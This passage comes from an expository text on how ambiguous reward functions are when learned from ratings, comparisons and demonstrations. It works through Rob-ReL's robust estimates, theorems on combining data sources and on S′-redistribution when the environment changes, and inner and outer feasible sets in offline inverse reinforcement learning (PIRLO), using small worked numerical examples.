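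No single reward function can make an agent choose a particular mixture. With m = 1/2 the two actions tie, so the agent may still take either one every time. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, two feasible reward functions give three actions the rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, 1, 0.5. The third action limits the regret to 0.5, while the regret for either of the others could be 1. But neither function, nor any average of the two, makes the third action better than both others. The reward function that leads to the robust choice is therefore outside the feasible set, and an objective with a minimal solution set would never return it.

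Maximising the worst-case return is a different rule from minimising the worst-case regret, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives an example in which the two lead to different choices. Maximising the worst-case return suits ratings badly because the choice depends on which outcome is set to zero. With A at 0 and C at 1, the safe action could return 0 while the risky one is always worth 0.5, so the rule picks the risky action. If we shift every reward function to put B at 0, the safe action always returns 0 and the risky one could be worth −0.5, so the rule picks the safe action. Ratings contain no information about that shift, and regret does not depend on it.

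Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one given policy is than another, which is a narrower problem than choosing a policy. The feedback can include error-free comparisons of trajectories or policies, and demonstrations within a known distance of optimal. Rob-ReL finds the largest and smallest differences in expected return that the feasible set allows and outputs their midpoint. For the safe and risky actions, the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the estimate is 0, with an error of at most 0.5.

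Their Theorem 5.3 guarantees that, with high probability, the error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen ε, and that Rob-ReL outputs the uninformativeness to within ε. The data and computing time needed grow only polynomially with problem size and 1/ε. The theorem assumes that some reward function satisfies all the feedback by some margin, so it does not apply to contradictory feedback. It also does not cover planning, but with only two candidate policies, the two extremes are enough to compute the best mixture.

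In a simulated driving task with six pieces of feedback, the true difference between two policies was 0.39. Rob-ReL calculated that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so either policy could have been better. It returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward function could have been wrong by up to twice as much.

### Combining sources of data

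A second source of data can shrink the set of remaining reward functions, as order and behaviour together did in the small decision problem. Theorem 4.1 of Skalse and colleagues shows that if two sources are incomparable, meaning that neither source's data determine the other's, then combining them leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. The combined data include each source's data, so they cannot be more ambiguous. If one source's data already determined the combined data, they would also determine the other source's data, which contradicts the assumption.

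The theorem guarantees that the second source separates some pair of reward functions, but this pair need not include the true one. For example, if a rater ranks B above both A and C, that ranking already implies that the safe action is best, so watching the rater choose between the actions adds no information.

Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments, because most data sources leave similar ambiguities when used in only one. Suppose a demonstrator acting on r₁ takes the risky action when it leads to C with probability 0.5 but not when that probability is 0.2. Together with the order of the outcomes, these two choices put m between 0.2 and 0.5.

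### Using the reward in a changed environment

Ambiguity that is harmless in the environment where a reward function is learned can cause harm when the agent acts in a different one. When A and C are equally likely, r₁ gives the risky action an average return of 2, and so does every reward function whose returns for A and C add up to 4. Skalse and colleagues call a change that preserves the expected reward of every action in every state an S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. Neither optimal behaviour nor preferences based on regret can reveal such a change, because both depend only on these averages.

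If the risky action leads to C with probability 0.6 instead, its expected return is 0.4G(A) + 0.6G(C), which equals 1.6 + 0.2G(C) because G(A) is 4 − G(C). Two functions that both give an average of 2 at even odds can now give different values. The risky action is worth 10 under a function with A at −38 and C at 42, and −10 under one with A at 62 and C at −58.

Theorem 4.2 generalises this example. We can choose any expected rewards in the new environment for the actions whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments, and some redistribution will produce them all. For each of these actions, the rewards of its possible next states must satisfy two equations, one for the expected reward under the old probabilities and one for the expected reward under the new. Both equations can hold at once because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

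The theorem applies only if the reward depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, a redistribution cannot change anything. Observed behaviour can still mislead a learner in that case, because it does not rule out the reversed returns of 4, 1 and 0 for A, B and C.

Ratings of whole trajectories are less vulnerable to a change in the odds because the rater judges A and C separately. Once the rater has ranked A, B and C, changing the odds cannot move the risky action's value outside the range from A to C. If the risky action leads to C with probability q, the smallest worst-case regret is q(1 − q), which falls from 0.25 to 0.24 when q rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

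### Inner and outer sets

Sometimes the data do not even determine which reward functions are compatible with them. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this problem for expert demonstrations when no more data can be collected. Whether a reward function makes the expert's behaviour optimal depends on what the untried actions would have led to, which the data do not show.

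Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli therefore define two sets. The sub-feasible set contains the reward functions that make the expert optimal under every set of transition probabilities that agrees with the data. The super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and they prove that no larger subset or smaller superset of it can be learned from such data. The sub-feasible set is like a minimal solution set because it includes only feasible reward functions, and the super-feasible set is like a complete one because it includes all of them.

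Suppose an expert always takes the safe action, which leads to B, and we know only that the risky action leads to A or C. Let A's return be 0, C's be 1, and B's be any number. If A and C are in fact equally likely, the expert is optimal whenever B's return is at least 0.5. Without knowing the odds, we can be sure the expert is optimal only if B's return is at least 1, and can rule it out only if B's return is below 0.

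Trying the risky action narrows the gap. If it leads to C in 55 of 100 trials, a learner that trusts this estimate would require B to be at least 0.55 and would wrongly exclude values between 0.5 and 0.55. The algorithm PIRLO allows for sampling error. With a 95% confidence interval, the inner set would start at about 0.65 and the outer set at about 0.45. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, with high probability, PIRLO's two sets enclose the true one even when the data are limited, though it needs more data than their simpler algorithm to reach the same accuracy. PIRLO can quickly check whether any proposed reward function belongs to either set, so it does not have to list their members.
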